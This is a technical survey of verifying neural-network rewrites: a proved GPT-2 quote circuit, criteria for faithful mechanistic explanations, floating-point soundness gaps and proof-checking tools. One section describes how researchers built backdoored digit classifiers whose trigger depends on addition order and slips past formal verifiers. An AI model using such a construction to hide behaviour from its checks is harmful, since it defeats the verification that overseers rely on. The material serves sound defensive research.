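The quote circuit had two attention heads, 7.11 (layer 7, head 11, counting from zero) and 9.0. For each, he searched for a short program that sets the attention weights from the tokens and their positions alone. Such a program might put all the weight on the last unclosed quotation mark. The program replaces the query-key product, but the head still moves information through its learned value and output matrices. For any given prompt, the attention weights are now constants and the rest of the head is linear.

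Hayes and colleagues judged their head programs by overlap with the original attention and by perplexity. Somani accepted a program only if the circuit made the right choice on every prompt in the list, but didn't require the program's attention pattern to match the original head's.

Installing a program usually disturbs the model, and the obvious remedy is to retrain the whole model until it behaves as before. The trouble is that retraining can restore the behaviour without using the program. Suppose the right answer's lead is

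αH + βB,

where H is the signal from the program head, B is the signal from some other route through the model, and both are positive when they favour the right answer. Retraining can raise β as easily as α. If β becomes large enough, the model answers correctly even without the program head.

Even in the 8,000-parameter model, one retrained version matched the original almost perfectly but could bypass the program. When Somani added a penalty for working without the programs, the computation moved to a later head. The small circuits depended on their programs only after he replaced that head too and strengthened the penalty.

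The same approach failed at GPT-2 scale. Two 10,000-step attempts did not reach exact agreement. A corrected version did, but deleting both programs together changed none of the model's choices. The penalties had reduced the right answer's lead on the backup route but never reversed it.

### Freezing every other parameter

To find out where the backup route came from, Somani tested the model as it was before he installed any programs. With heads 7.11 and 9.0 both removed, it still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98.1%). With the whole selected circuit removed, it chose correctly on 710, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. Most of the backup route was therefore already in the original model, and retraining only extended it to the last 24 prompts.

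Somani's solution, constrained calibration, freezes every parameter outside the program heads, so only α can change in the formula above. Removing the program heads leaves βB, which calibration does not change, so calibration cannot create a new bypass. This follows from the design, so no experiment is needed to establish it. Somani also records hashes of the frozen parameters before and after calibration, so anyone with the files can check that the parameters did not change.

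With the programs installed but not calibrated, the full model was wrong on 23 prompts. Somani tried three calibrations, from fewest to most adjustable numbers: one strength per head, one strength per channel, and full retraining of the two heads' value and output matrices. All three brought both the circuit and the full model to 1,280 correct choices, so adjusting two numbers was enough. He kept the version with retrained matrices because it had the lowest perplexity of the three, 25.57. Perplexity was 24.67 before he installed the programs and about 22.97 for the unmodified GPT-2 in the earlier table, so all the changes together raised it by about 11%.

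The old bypass remains after calibration. With both program heads removed, the finished model still answers 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so the full model needs the programs for only 24 prompts, although they are essential to the circuit on its own. Somani had also planned to require that each program head be individually necessary. Head 9.0 was not, so he changed the criterion and reports the change in the paper.

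### What the verifier proved

A final search on the full list dropped head 9.0 and left a chain with three edges:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head 7.11 → logits.

It resembles the string-closing circuit from the weight-sparse models, in which an early MLP also detects the quotation mark and one later head copies its type.

For a fixed prompt, the program's attention weights are constants. The verifier uses exact fractions to compute which side of zero each LeakyReLU's input is on, and the whole circuit then reduces to two exact logits.

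| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | Holds on all 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | Holds on all 1,280 prompts |
| Edge necessity | 640 prompts on which each edge is needed |
| Robustness | Holds for ε = 0.01, with a smallest certified radius of about 0.01515 |

The checks took 66.61 seconds in total. An older encoding, which gave the solver every intermediate value as a variable, took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt. At that rate, the full list would have taken about a week.

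The edge result is less impressive than it sounds because the circuit is a chain. Cutting any edge stops all information about the quotation mark from reaching the output, so the circuit makes the same choice every time and is wrong on exactly the half of the prompts that need the other mark.

When Somani removed normalisation, the stream's fixed standard deviation near the output was about 0.3. A radius of 0.015 therefore lets every entry move by about 5% of that standard deviation.

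The proof covers only the modified model. The original model's attention heads may work differently from the programs, and it may contain no three-edge circuit for the task. The proof also covers only the listed prompts, and Somani published a synthetic input of at most three tokens on which the claim fails. No bracket circuit has been verified at this scale.

### Whether enumeration would have been enough

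Somani accepts that, with only 1,280 prompts, running the circuit on each one would be enough to compare the choices. He says his verifier also finds prompts on which each edge is needed, checks invariance exactly, proves robustness to infinitely many disturbances, and produces a record that others can follow from the exported weights to the final arithmetic.

Most of these extras don't require a solver either. Deleting each edge in turn and rerunning the list takes 3,840 runs. Invariance follows from equivalence whenever the reference program ignores the irrelevant content. Robustness requires more than enumeration, but the radius formula establishes it with one division per prompt. The final comparisons took no measurable solver time. Enumeration in ordinary software would lack the exact arithmetic and the auditable record, which are useful but modest additions.

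The reply is more convincing as a defence of the method. Somani writes that "we must build the object we can verify". The same circuit with its neural attention was too hard to encode, and two changes to the model reduced it to arithmetic.

A proof that covered unlisted prompts would answer the objection better, and the circuit's structure suggests that one might be feasible. MLP 0 works on one position at a time and, within this circuit, reads only the embedding, so what head 7.11 copies from a position depends only on the token there and its place in the text. With a few kinds of quotation-mark token and 1,024 positions, there are a few thousand cases to check. Checking them would cover every prompt on which the program attends only to the correct opening mark. One would still have to prove when the program does that, and the known failure shows that some conditions would be needed. Somani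 does not report attempting such a proof.

### Replications and other edits with proofs

Somani's paper is a single-author preprint, last revised in July 2026, and by October no one appeared to have independently replicated the full experiment. He has released the code and the records for each prompt. Normalisation removal has much better support, since three separate teams have done it on different models.

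Proofs about edits to networks have a longer history outside interpretability. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work on "provable repair", which changes a faulty network so that its outputs provably meet a specification.

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove what an edit does to behaviour. Their networks have a separate output for each skill, and a positive output means the skill is present. An edit removes skill A if the edited network's output for A is at most 0 for every input in a continuous region. They prove separately that the network keeps skill B. Deleting Somani's two heads would fail this kind of test, because the model still closes most quotes correctly without them.

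They also prove that no finite, deterministic test that only queries the network can establish removal, even if it chooses each query in light of the earlier answers. Suppose an engineer tests a skill at inputs 0.002 apart, including 0.500 and 0.502. Three ReLU neurons can add a narrow tent to the output:

β[ReLU(x − 0.5004) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.5016)].

This tent function is 0 at every tested input and peaks at 0.501. If we subtract half the peak's height, the output is negative at every tested input but positive between 0.5007 and 0.5013, so the skill survives there. A finite list of tests always leaves gaps, and a tent can fit into one of them. In Uddin and colleagues' example, an edit passed 40,401 grid tests and 300 random ones before a solver found the input where the skill survived.

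Ordinary training can also produce such pockets. A search of 80 small trained models for each number of inputs found no pockets in models with two or three inputs, and three pockets in models with four or five. Each pocket took up less than 1.5 millionths of the domain.

Uddin and colleagues use an exact solver for networks made of linear pieces. For a small transformer with ordinary softmax and layer normalisation, they switch to bound propagation, which handles disturbances in about nine times as many dimensions. The two methods give the same certified radius where both apply. The regions consist of embedding vectors, so they include points that match no actual text. Removing a skill also requires an exact definition of it, and the researchers concede that real-world harms may not have one.

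## Whether a matching rewrite explains the original

An equivalence proof shows that a rewrite returns the same outputs as the original component, but not that it computes them in the same way, even if the outputs match exactly on every input.

### Two programs that sort

Two programs can sort digits by different methods and still return the same output for every list, whatever its length. A counting program uses ten counters to record how often each digit occurs, then writes out each digit from 0 to 9 that many times. A swapping program swaps neighbouring entries that are in the wrong order until the list is sorted. For the list 7, 2, 7, the counting program counts one 2 and two 7s, while the swapping program swaps the first two entries. Both return 2, 7, 7.

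Suppose a trained network sorts by counting, and a researcher extracts from it a program that sorts by swapping. A verifier would find no input in the domain on which their outputs differ, but the program would wrongly describe how the network works. If a fault kept the network's counter for 7 at zero, every 7 would vanish from the output, and the swapping program has no part whose failure would have this effect. The two also differ outside the domain, where the swapping program can sort a list that contains 12 but the network cannot, because it has no counter for 12.

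Matching outputs are enough for an engineer who only wants to replace the network, provided the domain covers every list the network will receive. They are also enough for auditing the outputs. For example, a proof that the swapping program never loses an entry also holds for the network on the same domain. But if a bank has to show that its credit model does not infer an applicant's sex along the way, it cannot do so with a rewrite that only makes the same decisions. Editing the network also requires knowing its mechanism, because the engineer has to know which weights to change.

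Neither kind of match guarantees anything about inputs outside the domain. Knowing about the counters is a good reason to expect trouble with 12, but a part of the network that was inactive on every list of digits could still become active and determine the output.

### Agreement at every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms for deciding whether a program describes a network's mechanism. The researcher divides the network and the program into the same number of steps. For each step i, the researcher also supplies a function α_i, which translates the network's activations after that step into the program's symbols, and a function γ_i, which translates symbols back into activations. Each axiom has to hold on all but a fraction ε of inputs:

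- **Prefix equivalence:** after the first i steps of both, the translated activations equal the program's state.
- **Component equivalence:** if the program's step i starts from the network's own translated activations, its result equals the translated activations after step i.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the program computes the first i steps and the network computes the rest, the output does not change.
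- **Component replaceability:** if the program computes only step i and the network computes everything else, the output does not change.

These axioms can expose the wrong sorting program. The lists 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 3 produce the same counters in the network. After one exchange, the swapping program holds 2, 3, 1 for the first list but still holds 1, 2, 3 for the second. No function α can turn one set of counters into two different lists, so prefix equivalence fails. But the result depends on how the program is divided into steps. If its first step were the whole sort, α could produce the sorted list from the counters, and all four axioms would hold.

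Checking each step separately is not enough, because errors accumulate. If each of 100 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on all of them, so two of the axioms concern prefixes of the chain. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from test inputs and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so their results are measured rather than proved.

### Modular addition under the axioms

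Their first case is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained it as a program that uses sines and cosines, much as Yip and colleagues' model does. The program encodes a and b, combines them into the sines and cosines of a + b, and scores each possible answer. Nanda and colleagues tested these three steps individually but did not test the accumulated error that the prefix axioms measure.

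The first two steps produce continuous values, which almost never match exactly, so the researcher has to decide when two values count as the same. Palumbo and colleagues rounded the first step's values to three decimal places. For the second step, they counted two states as the same if they led to the same final behaviour in the network and in the program. They then found no mismatch on the test set, and ε was 0.000335. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, ε was 1, so practically every test input produced a mismatch.

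The second step's definition of "the same" depends on what happens later, so passing this check is close to passing another check on the output. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the check can show about the network's internals. The network's state contains the information needed for the right answer, but it does not hold the program's sines and cosines exactly. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so checking all of them would have given an exact figure instead of a confidence interval.

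### A program with better answers and worse internals

The other case study is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "A or not B", and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 assignments of true and false to try. The model is right on 99.76% of test formulas.

According to Palumbo and colleagues, the first layer gathers the two halves of each clause at one position. The model then tries every assignment in the second layer, where 34 neurons respond to formulas that hold under particular assignments. It outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

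There are two versions of the neurons' conditions. In the simple version, a neuron is active if the formula holds under at least one assignment on that neuron's list. The other version uses small decision trees, which allow exceptions. For neuron 29, the simple condition is that the formula holds when only the second and third variables are true. The tree adds that the formula must not hold under either of two other assignments.

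| Upper bound on the share of formulas with a mismatch | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| In which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| In the final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple version predicts the model's answers better but its neurons worse, so anyone choosing between the two versions by comparing outputs would pick the less accurate description of the internals.

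Both versions also needed boosted activations to control the model. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5, but they set active neurons to 2 when they translated the program's state back into activations. Without this boost, the substitution changed up to 13.5% of answers for the simple lists and 24.9% for the trees. This is probably because several moderately active neurons often have to add up before the model answers "satisfiable", whereas one is enough in the program.

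To show why the prefix axioms matter, they replaced 1% of the clauses in the program's first step with random ones. The check on the last step alone still gave 0.4%, but the error bound for the whole program rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

### Causal abstraction

The main earlier standard is causal abstraction, under which a program counts as a faithful simplification of a network if interventions on the program have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present it in *Causal Abstraction* as a common theory for many interpretability methods, including patching. They want to rule out "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings.

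The usual test is an interchange intervention. Suppose a program adds three numbers by first storing s = x1 + x2 and then adding x3, and a researcher thinks that a certain neuron in the network holds s. The researcher runs the program and the network on the base input (1, 2, 3), but sets s and the neuron to the values they take on a source input, (4, 5, 9). In the program, s becomes 9 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If the neuron instead holds x2 + x3, it becomes 14 and the network returns 1 + 14 = 15, even though the program and the network agree on every input without the intervention. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such paired interventions that give the same output.

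This is a much stronger test than running both on ordinary inputs, but it still compares only outputs. Palumbo and colleagues object that it never checks directly whether the internal states match. Suppose a network stores 1/x where the program stores x. Interchange interventions cannot detect the difference, because swapping in the value from another input changes the output of both in the same way. The axioms can detect it if α and γ must be linear. If α may take reciprocals, the axioms also hold, but the translation then does part of the computation.

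### When the translation does the work

Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons. Researchers therefore transform the activations, swap some of the transformed values, and transform the result back. This transformation, called an alignment map, is usually linear, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require that.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One is that different inputs produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activations and carry out the proposed algorithm itself. Another is that every possible output has some activations that lead to it, so the map can choose ones that give the answer the algorithm requires.

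Their experiments used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". When the maps were nonlinear, untrained language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on this task. These models cannot do the task, so the perfect score reflects the power of the map.

Requiring linear maps avoids this, but may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, but they found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. A high score with a simple map is therefore better evidence than the same score with a complicated one, though nobody has established how simple the map must be.

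### Many explanations of one small network

Even when the translation is restricted, more than one explanation can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then found, on average, 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

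One neuron can support several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so it returns 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible pairs. It computes OR if we count any value above 0 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". Later neurons rule out some of these choices, but evidently not enough to leave only one. Part of the ambiguity comes from requiring the interpretation to be a logic gate, since the simplest description of this neuron is that it adds.

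Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers but did not remove the problem. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

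Some of these circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect, because the search did not require them to be minimal. But preferring the sparsest ones still left more than one explanation. So proving that a circuit agrees with a network does not show that it is the only one that does. For example, Somani's altered GPT-2 still closes most quotes correctly without its verified heads.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. This reply is fairly convincing for the 159 mappings, since each correctly predicted the effects of swapping the values it specified. It is less convincing for the 85 circuits, which had to match only the network's ordinary outputs.

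### Comparing everything that implements an explanation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that one network can have many explanations and ask instead whether two models share one. Their method estimates this without requiring anyone to write the explanation down. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

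To compare two models, the method creates a variant of each by altering parts that do not affect the task. It then checks whether each model's hidden activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn one into the other with little error. If the two models work in the same way, each model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the models' own variants are always closer, the score is 0.

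The first experiment resembles the example of the two sorting programs. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four hand-written programs sorted the numbers and compared the result with 1, 2, …, 10, while two used counting to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva turned each program into 100 different transformers, all at least 96% accurate. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. So the method distinguished networks that compute nearly the same answers in different ways.

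They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the John and Mary task, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. If a 2.8-billion-parameter model works like one with 160 million, researchers could study the smaller one instead.

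This approach still has the problem with flexible maps. Whether a network implements an explanation depends on which maps the researcher allows, and Sun and Toneva note that if all maps are allowed, an explanation that contains no information about the internals fits every circuit. Their upper bound on the difference between two explanations also becomes looser as the explanations become vaguer. A high score does not identify the shared algorithm, so someone still has to find and describe it.

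### Whether people can use the result

A rewrite can pass all these tests and still be hard to understand. Palumbo and colleagues leave readability out of their axioms because they consider it subjective and dependent on the field. A limited search found no study that gave people an extracted program or circuit and measured whether it helped them predict a network's outputs, find its faults or edit it.

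The evidence comes from researchers using their own explanations. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would confuse their model, but they had discovered the circuit themselves. Someone else might not have made that prediction, or might have found the fault sooner by testing. In an experiment, researchers could give one group the program and another only a set of test results, then ask both to predict the network's output on new inputs, including some that the network gets wrong.

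Without such experiments, researchers often rely on length. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Short programs have the advantage that they can't contain many special cases. But length depends on the vocabulary. For example, max(x1, x2) is short only because the maximum already has a name. Counting parts can also mislead, because a plus sign and a neural network each count as one part. In Huang and colleagues' bracket program, for instance, one of the four lines is a neural network. The satisfiability model's method can be described in one sentence, "try every assignment", but the description that best matches its neurons is a list of 34 conditions with exceptions.

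Names like "maximum" or "counter" help readers use what they already know, but an equivalence proof does not check them. If someone swapped the names "opening" and "closing" throughout a bracket program, the proof would still succeed and the names would mislead readers. A verifier could check some names separately by treating them as specifications. For example, it could try to prove that a variable called "depth" always equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. This would not work for a name like "polite tone", which has no exact definition.

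## How far a certificate can be trusted

Suppose a verifier reports that a rewrite matches a component on every input in the domain, and an engineer installs the rewrite. The proof applies to the running system only if five things are right.

| What must be right | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The specification | The domain leaves out inputs that the model receives |
| The translation of the model | An export tool records one run of the model and misses a branch that this run did not take |
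| The verifier | A bug makes it skip a case |
| The arithmetic | The proof concerns real numbers, but the model rounds its results |
| The hardware and its software | A graphics processor adds numbers in an order that the proof did not allow for |

BlockCert's measured certificates avoid some of these risks because they come from running the model, but they cover only the recorded prompts.

### A sum that depends on its order

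The proofs about the small network f treated it as a function of real numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, the weight 0.98 becomes roughly 0.98000002. Between 2^24 (16,777,216) and 2^25, the format can store only even whole numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the terms are added.

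| Order of the sum | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 | 16,777,217 rounds to 16,777,216 | 0 |
| 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 | Nothing needs rounding | 1 |

A neuron with hundreds of inputs adds hundreds of products. A graphics processor splits that work among many small processors, and the order of the additions can depend on the software library, the chip and the number of network inputs it handles at once. On some systems the order changes from run to run.

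Careful verifiers already allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the first order above, this gives a range from 0 to 2, which contains both results. In the second order nothing needs rounding, so the verifier calculates a sum of exactly 1. That is correct for real numbers, but a computer that adds in the first order returns 0.

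Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network could return. They prove that interval methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, and that the same is true of the methods behind CROWN and zonotopes.

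### Backdoors that depend on the computer

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this gap. They took a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, and added a neuron whose weights form a sum like the one above. Depending on the result, the network either classifies normally or activates a backdoor that makes it give wrong answers. Accuracy was 98.11% normally and 0.11% with the backdoor active.

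One backdoor depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and the other three depend on the order of addition. In the hardest of these three, the neuron adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts 2^53, which gives 512. Adding 2^53 before the ones and subtracting it after them gives 0, because the 64-bit floating-point format skips odd numbers above 2^53 and rounding removes each 1.

Szász and colleagues ran the three order-dependent networks in all eight combinations of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They also tested all the networks with ten configurations of eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, which is closely related to the competition winner α,β-CROWN. A configuration passed if it certified none of 100 test images.

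| What activates the backdoor | Settings in which it was active | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The precision it was built for | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, medium version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hard version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the easy version, the same library on the same graphics processor got 0.11% of images right when processing them one at a time and 98.11% when processing ten at once. All the verifiers caught this version because their intervals happened to include the harmful result.

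The hard version is weaker evidence of a practical danger, since it was never active in any setting. To build these networks, an attacker must also put enormous weights next to tiny ones, which an inspector might notice. Ordinary networks are not completely safe either. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who created misclassified inputs just by changing the order of operations.

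Szász and colleagues propose that verification should target the deployed network, but they do not offer a practically sound verifier. They expect this approach to require strong assumptions about the computer. If the computer always adds in the same known order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules, and its interval bounds will be sound. If the order can vary, the verifier needs to find the order that gives the lowest or highest result. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

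### Exact fractions and error margins

Somani used exact rational arithmetic for the quote circuit, which removes rounding errors from the verifier but does not change the running model. The proof therefore still applies to the model in real-number arithmetic, unless the running model also computes with exact fractions.

An error margin deals with the running model more directly. Numerical analysts have a standard bound for adding n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic with rounding to the nearest value:

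error ≤ (n − 1) × 2^−24 × (|x_1| + |x_2| + … + |x_n|).

This holds for every order of addition, provided no result is too large for the format. For the three-number sum, the margin is about 4, which is enough to cover both 0 and 1. A verifier that used such margins would correctly return "unknown" on the backdoored networks. For f, a similar calculation that includes the rounding of 0.98 gives a margin below 0.000001. The proof that f ≤ 1 therefore becomes a proof that f ≤ 1.000001 on any computer with at least this precision.

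So a verifier does not need to find the worst order if it can accept a looser bound. In a deep network, though, the margins can grow from layer to layer, like the errors of approximate transformer blocks. An engineer also has to know the lowest precision the hardware uses anywhere in the calculation.

Another option is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where numbers are evenly spaced. Additions are then exact in any order, as long as the total stays within the representable range. Szász and colleagues mention this as a possible route to practically sound verification.

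### What a proof of "no counterexample" contains

A verifier can also make mistakes unrelated to deployment. Verifiers are complicated programs, and many call general-purpose optimisation software that rounds numbers. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploits this rounding, and three of the verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested gave wrong results on it.

Running the network can confirm a counterexample, but a report that none exists needs other evidence. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, that records a proof as it searches.

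Take the claim that f never reaches 1.01. The query asks for inputs between −1 and 1 with y ≥ 1.01. Write h1, h2 and h3 for the outputs of ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2). The proof is a tree that splits the query by the signs of neurons, as in branch and bound. In the case where x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≥ 0, the network satisfies

0.98h1 + h2 − h3 − y = 0

x1 − x2 − h1 = 0

x2 − h2 = 0.

The proof stores one multiplier for each equation, here 1, 0.98 and 1. Multiplying and adding gives

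0.98x1 + 0.02x2 − h3 − y = 0.

The left side has a maximum of −0.01, reached when x1 and x2 are 1, h3 is 0 and y is 1.01. It can therefore never be 0, so this case contains no counterexample. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

When x1 ≤ x2, h1 is 0 and the top equation becomes h2 − h3 − y = 0. Its left side is at most 1 − 0 − 1.01 = −0.01. This relies on h2 ≤ 1, which is not in the query but which the verifier derived from x2 ≤ 1 and the shape of the ReLU. Multipliers for linear equations cannot express that step, so the proof records it as a lemma with its own justification. The remaining case, x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≤ 0, gives at most −0.03.

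To replay the proof, a checker confirms that each split covers both signs of a neuron, checks the lemmas, and repeats the multiplication and addition in each case. It does not have to search, so it can be much simpler than the verifier, and using exact fractions is practical.

### Making the proofs smaller

Verifiers derive many bounds that turn out to be useless. If Marabou had also recorded the lemma h3 ≤ 1, the proof would work without it, because the calculations above use only the lower limit of h3. Isac and colleagues start from the finished cases, trace which lemmas each calculation uses and what those lemmas depend on, and delete the rest.

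They then look for lemmas that the proof uses but does not need. If the verifier already had the looser bound h2 ≤ 1.005, the case x1 ≤ x2 would give −0.005 instead of −0.01, which is still negative, so the sharper lemma can be removed too.

The table gives averages for the version that removes as many lemmas as possible from each calculation. Proof size is the number of stored lists of multipliers.

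| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
| Safety of control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 2.6 s |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| Wine types | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 0.96 s |

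Verification itself took anywhere from 2% less time to 24% more. The smaller proofs also use less memory. On ACAS Xu, the original program ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries. Tracing dependencies alone eliminated these failures and raised the number of completed proofs from 82 to 107.

Proof-producing verification lags far behind the fastest tools. On safeNLP, the best version completed 219 proofs with up to two and a half hours per query, while α,β-CROWN proved 433 claims in the 2025 competition. Part of the gap comes from other differences between the tools and from the different computers used. Marabou's proof format does not cover straight-line bounds like those of CROWN, and Isac and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

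The experiments used Marabou's own checker, which is less independent than a separate program. Desmartin and colleagues have built a certified checker in the proof assistant Imandra, and Isac and colleagues plan to extend it to lemmas. For one ACAS Xu query, some runs failed the check and others ran out of memory. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability in Marabou, which is the kind of problem a checker is meant to expose.

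### Networks inside a proof assistant

A proof assistant such as Isabelle or Lean uses a small core, called the kernel, to check each step of a proof. Defining the network in the proof assistant removes some of the translation between tools.

Brucker and Stell define feed-forward networks in Isabelle in two ways, as a graph of neurons and as a sequence of layers. They prove that the two definitions give the same results for networks that both can represent. Their import command decodes the binary file in which TensorFlow.js, a machine-learning library, stores a network's weights. By default, the command converts the weights to real numbers, so the resulting proofs do not cover rounding. They verify safety and correctness properties of example networks, including one that classifies lines, and describe these case studies as small.

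Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues report in *Vehicle* that the largest network anyone had verified purely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers can handle up to millions. Their specification language and compiler, also called Vehicle, therefore uses a specialised verifier to prove a property of the network, and a proof assistant then uses that property to prove something about the whole system.

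Their example is a simulated car on a straight road 6 metres wide. The network reads the current and previous sensor measurements of the car's sideways position and adjusts its sideways speed. Daggitt and colleagues proved in the assistant Agda that the car never leaves the road if three conditions hold:

- The wind speed never changes by more than 1 per time step.
- The sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.
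- Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one lies between −1.25 and 1.25.

Only the last condition is about the three-layer network. Marabou verified that condition, so the final theorem depends on Marabou's result being correct.

The network's inputs are scaled from metres to a range of 0 to 1, so the limit of 3.25 metres becomes a range from 0.09375 to 0.90625, and one of the two queries includes the condition 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75. An engineer writing that condition by hand could easily make a mistake that nobody noticed. Vehicle generates the condition from a specification in metres, which an expert on cars can read, and uses the same specification for training and for the Agda proof.

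In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) bring more of the process into one proof assistant, Lean. A user defines a network once and can then interpret it with real numbers, intervals or 32-bit arithmetic. Lean's kernel cannot verify claims about the computer's built-in floating-point numbers, so they wrote a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic. They proved that its core operations match real arithmetic followed by rounding, as long as nothing overflows, and provided lemmas for adding up rounding errors across a network. They also proved that backpropagation, the procedure that computes how a network's output changes with its weights, is correct for any network built from operations with correct derivative rules.

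The bit-level arithmetic is slow. One step in the search for a safe controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times longer. Graphics processors are faster, but the proofs don't cover their code, and George and colleagues state as an assumption that it agrees with the Lean definitions.

The verified examples are small. One is a digit classifier with a single linear layer and 650 parameters. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 per input. On 30 queries about a larger digit network, TorchLean's own bounds proved 6, while bounds from an external version of α-CROWN would prove 13. George and colleagues call the 6 results Lean-verified, but those results come from running a Lean program that replayed the bounds in the computer's built-in arithmetic. Lean's kernel has not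 checked them as theorems.

### Giving the query an exact meaning

A verifier can also prove the wrong property if it interprets a query differently from the person who wrote it. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the shared query format, had no formal grammar, and different verifiers accepted incompatible variants of it. The format also had no way to specify whether a query concerned real numbers or 32-bit ones.

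Roy and colleagues define a VNN-LIB 2.0 query mathematically as asking whether, given the network files, some input makes all the stated conditions true. They wrote the grammar, the rules for number types and this definition in Agda, which checks that the three are consistent with each other. Developers could use the definition to prove a verifier or a proof checker correct.

The networks are stored in a separate format, ONNX, which has no formal definition and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB in terms of what a network format must supply, such as its number types and the function that each file computes. This means a new release of ONNX does not require a new VNN-LIB. However, the meaning of a query about a particular file will not be fully defined until ONNX has a formal definition.

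A comparison of f with g, the version of it that computes the maximum exactly, looks like this after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
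(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (or (> (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.04)
            (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.04)))
```

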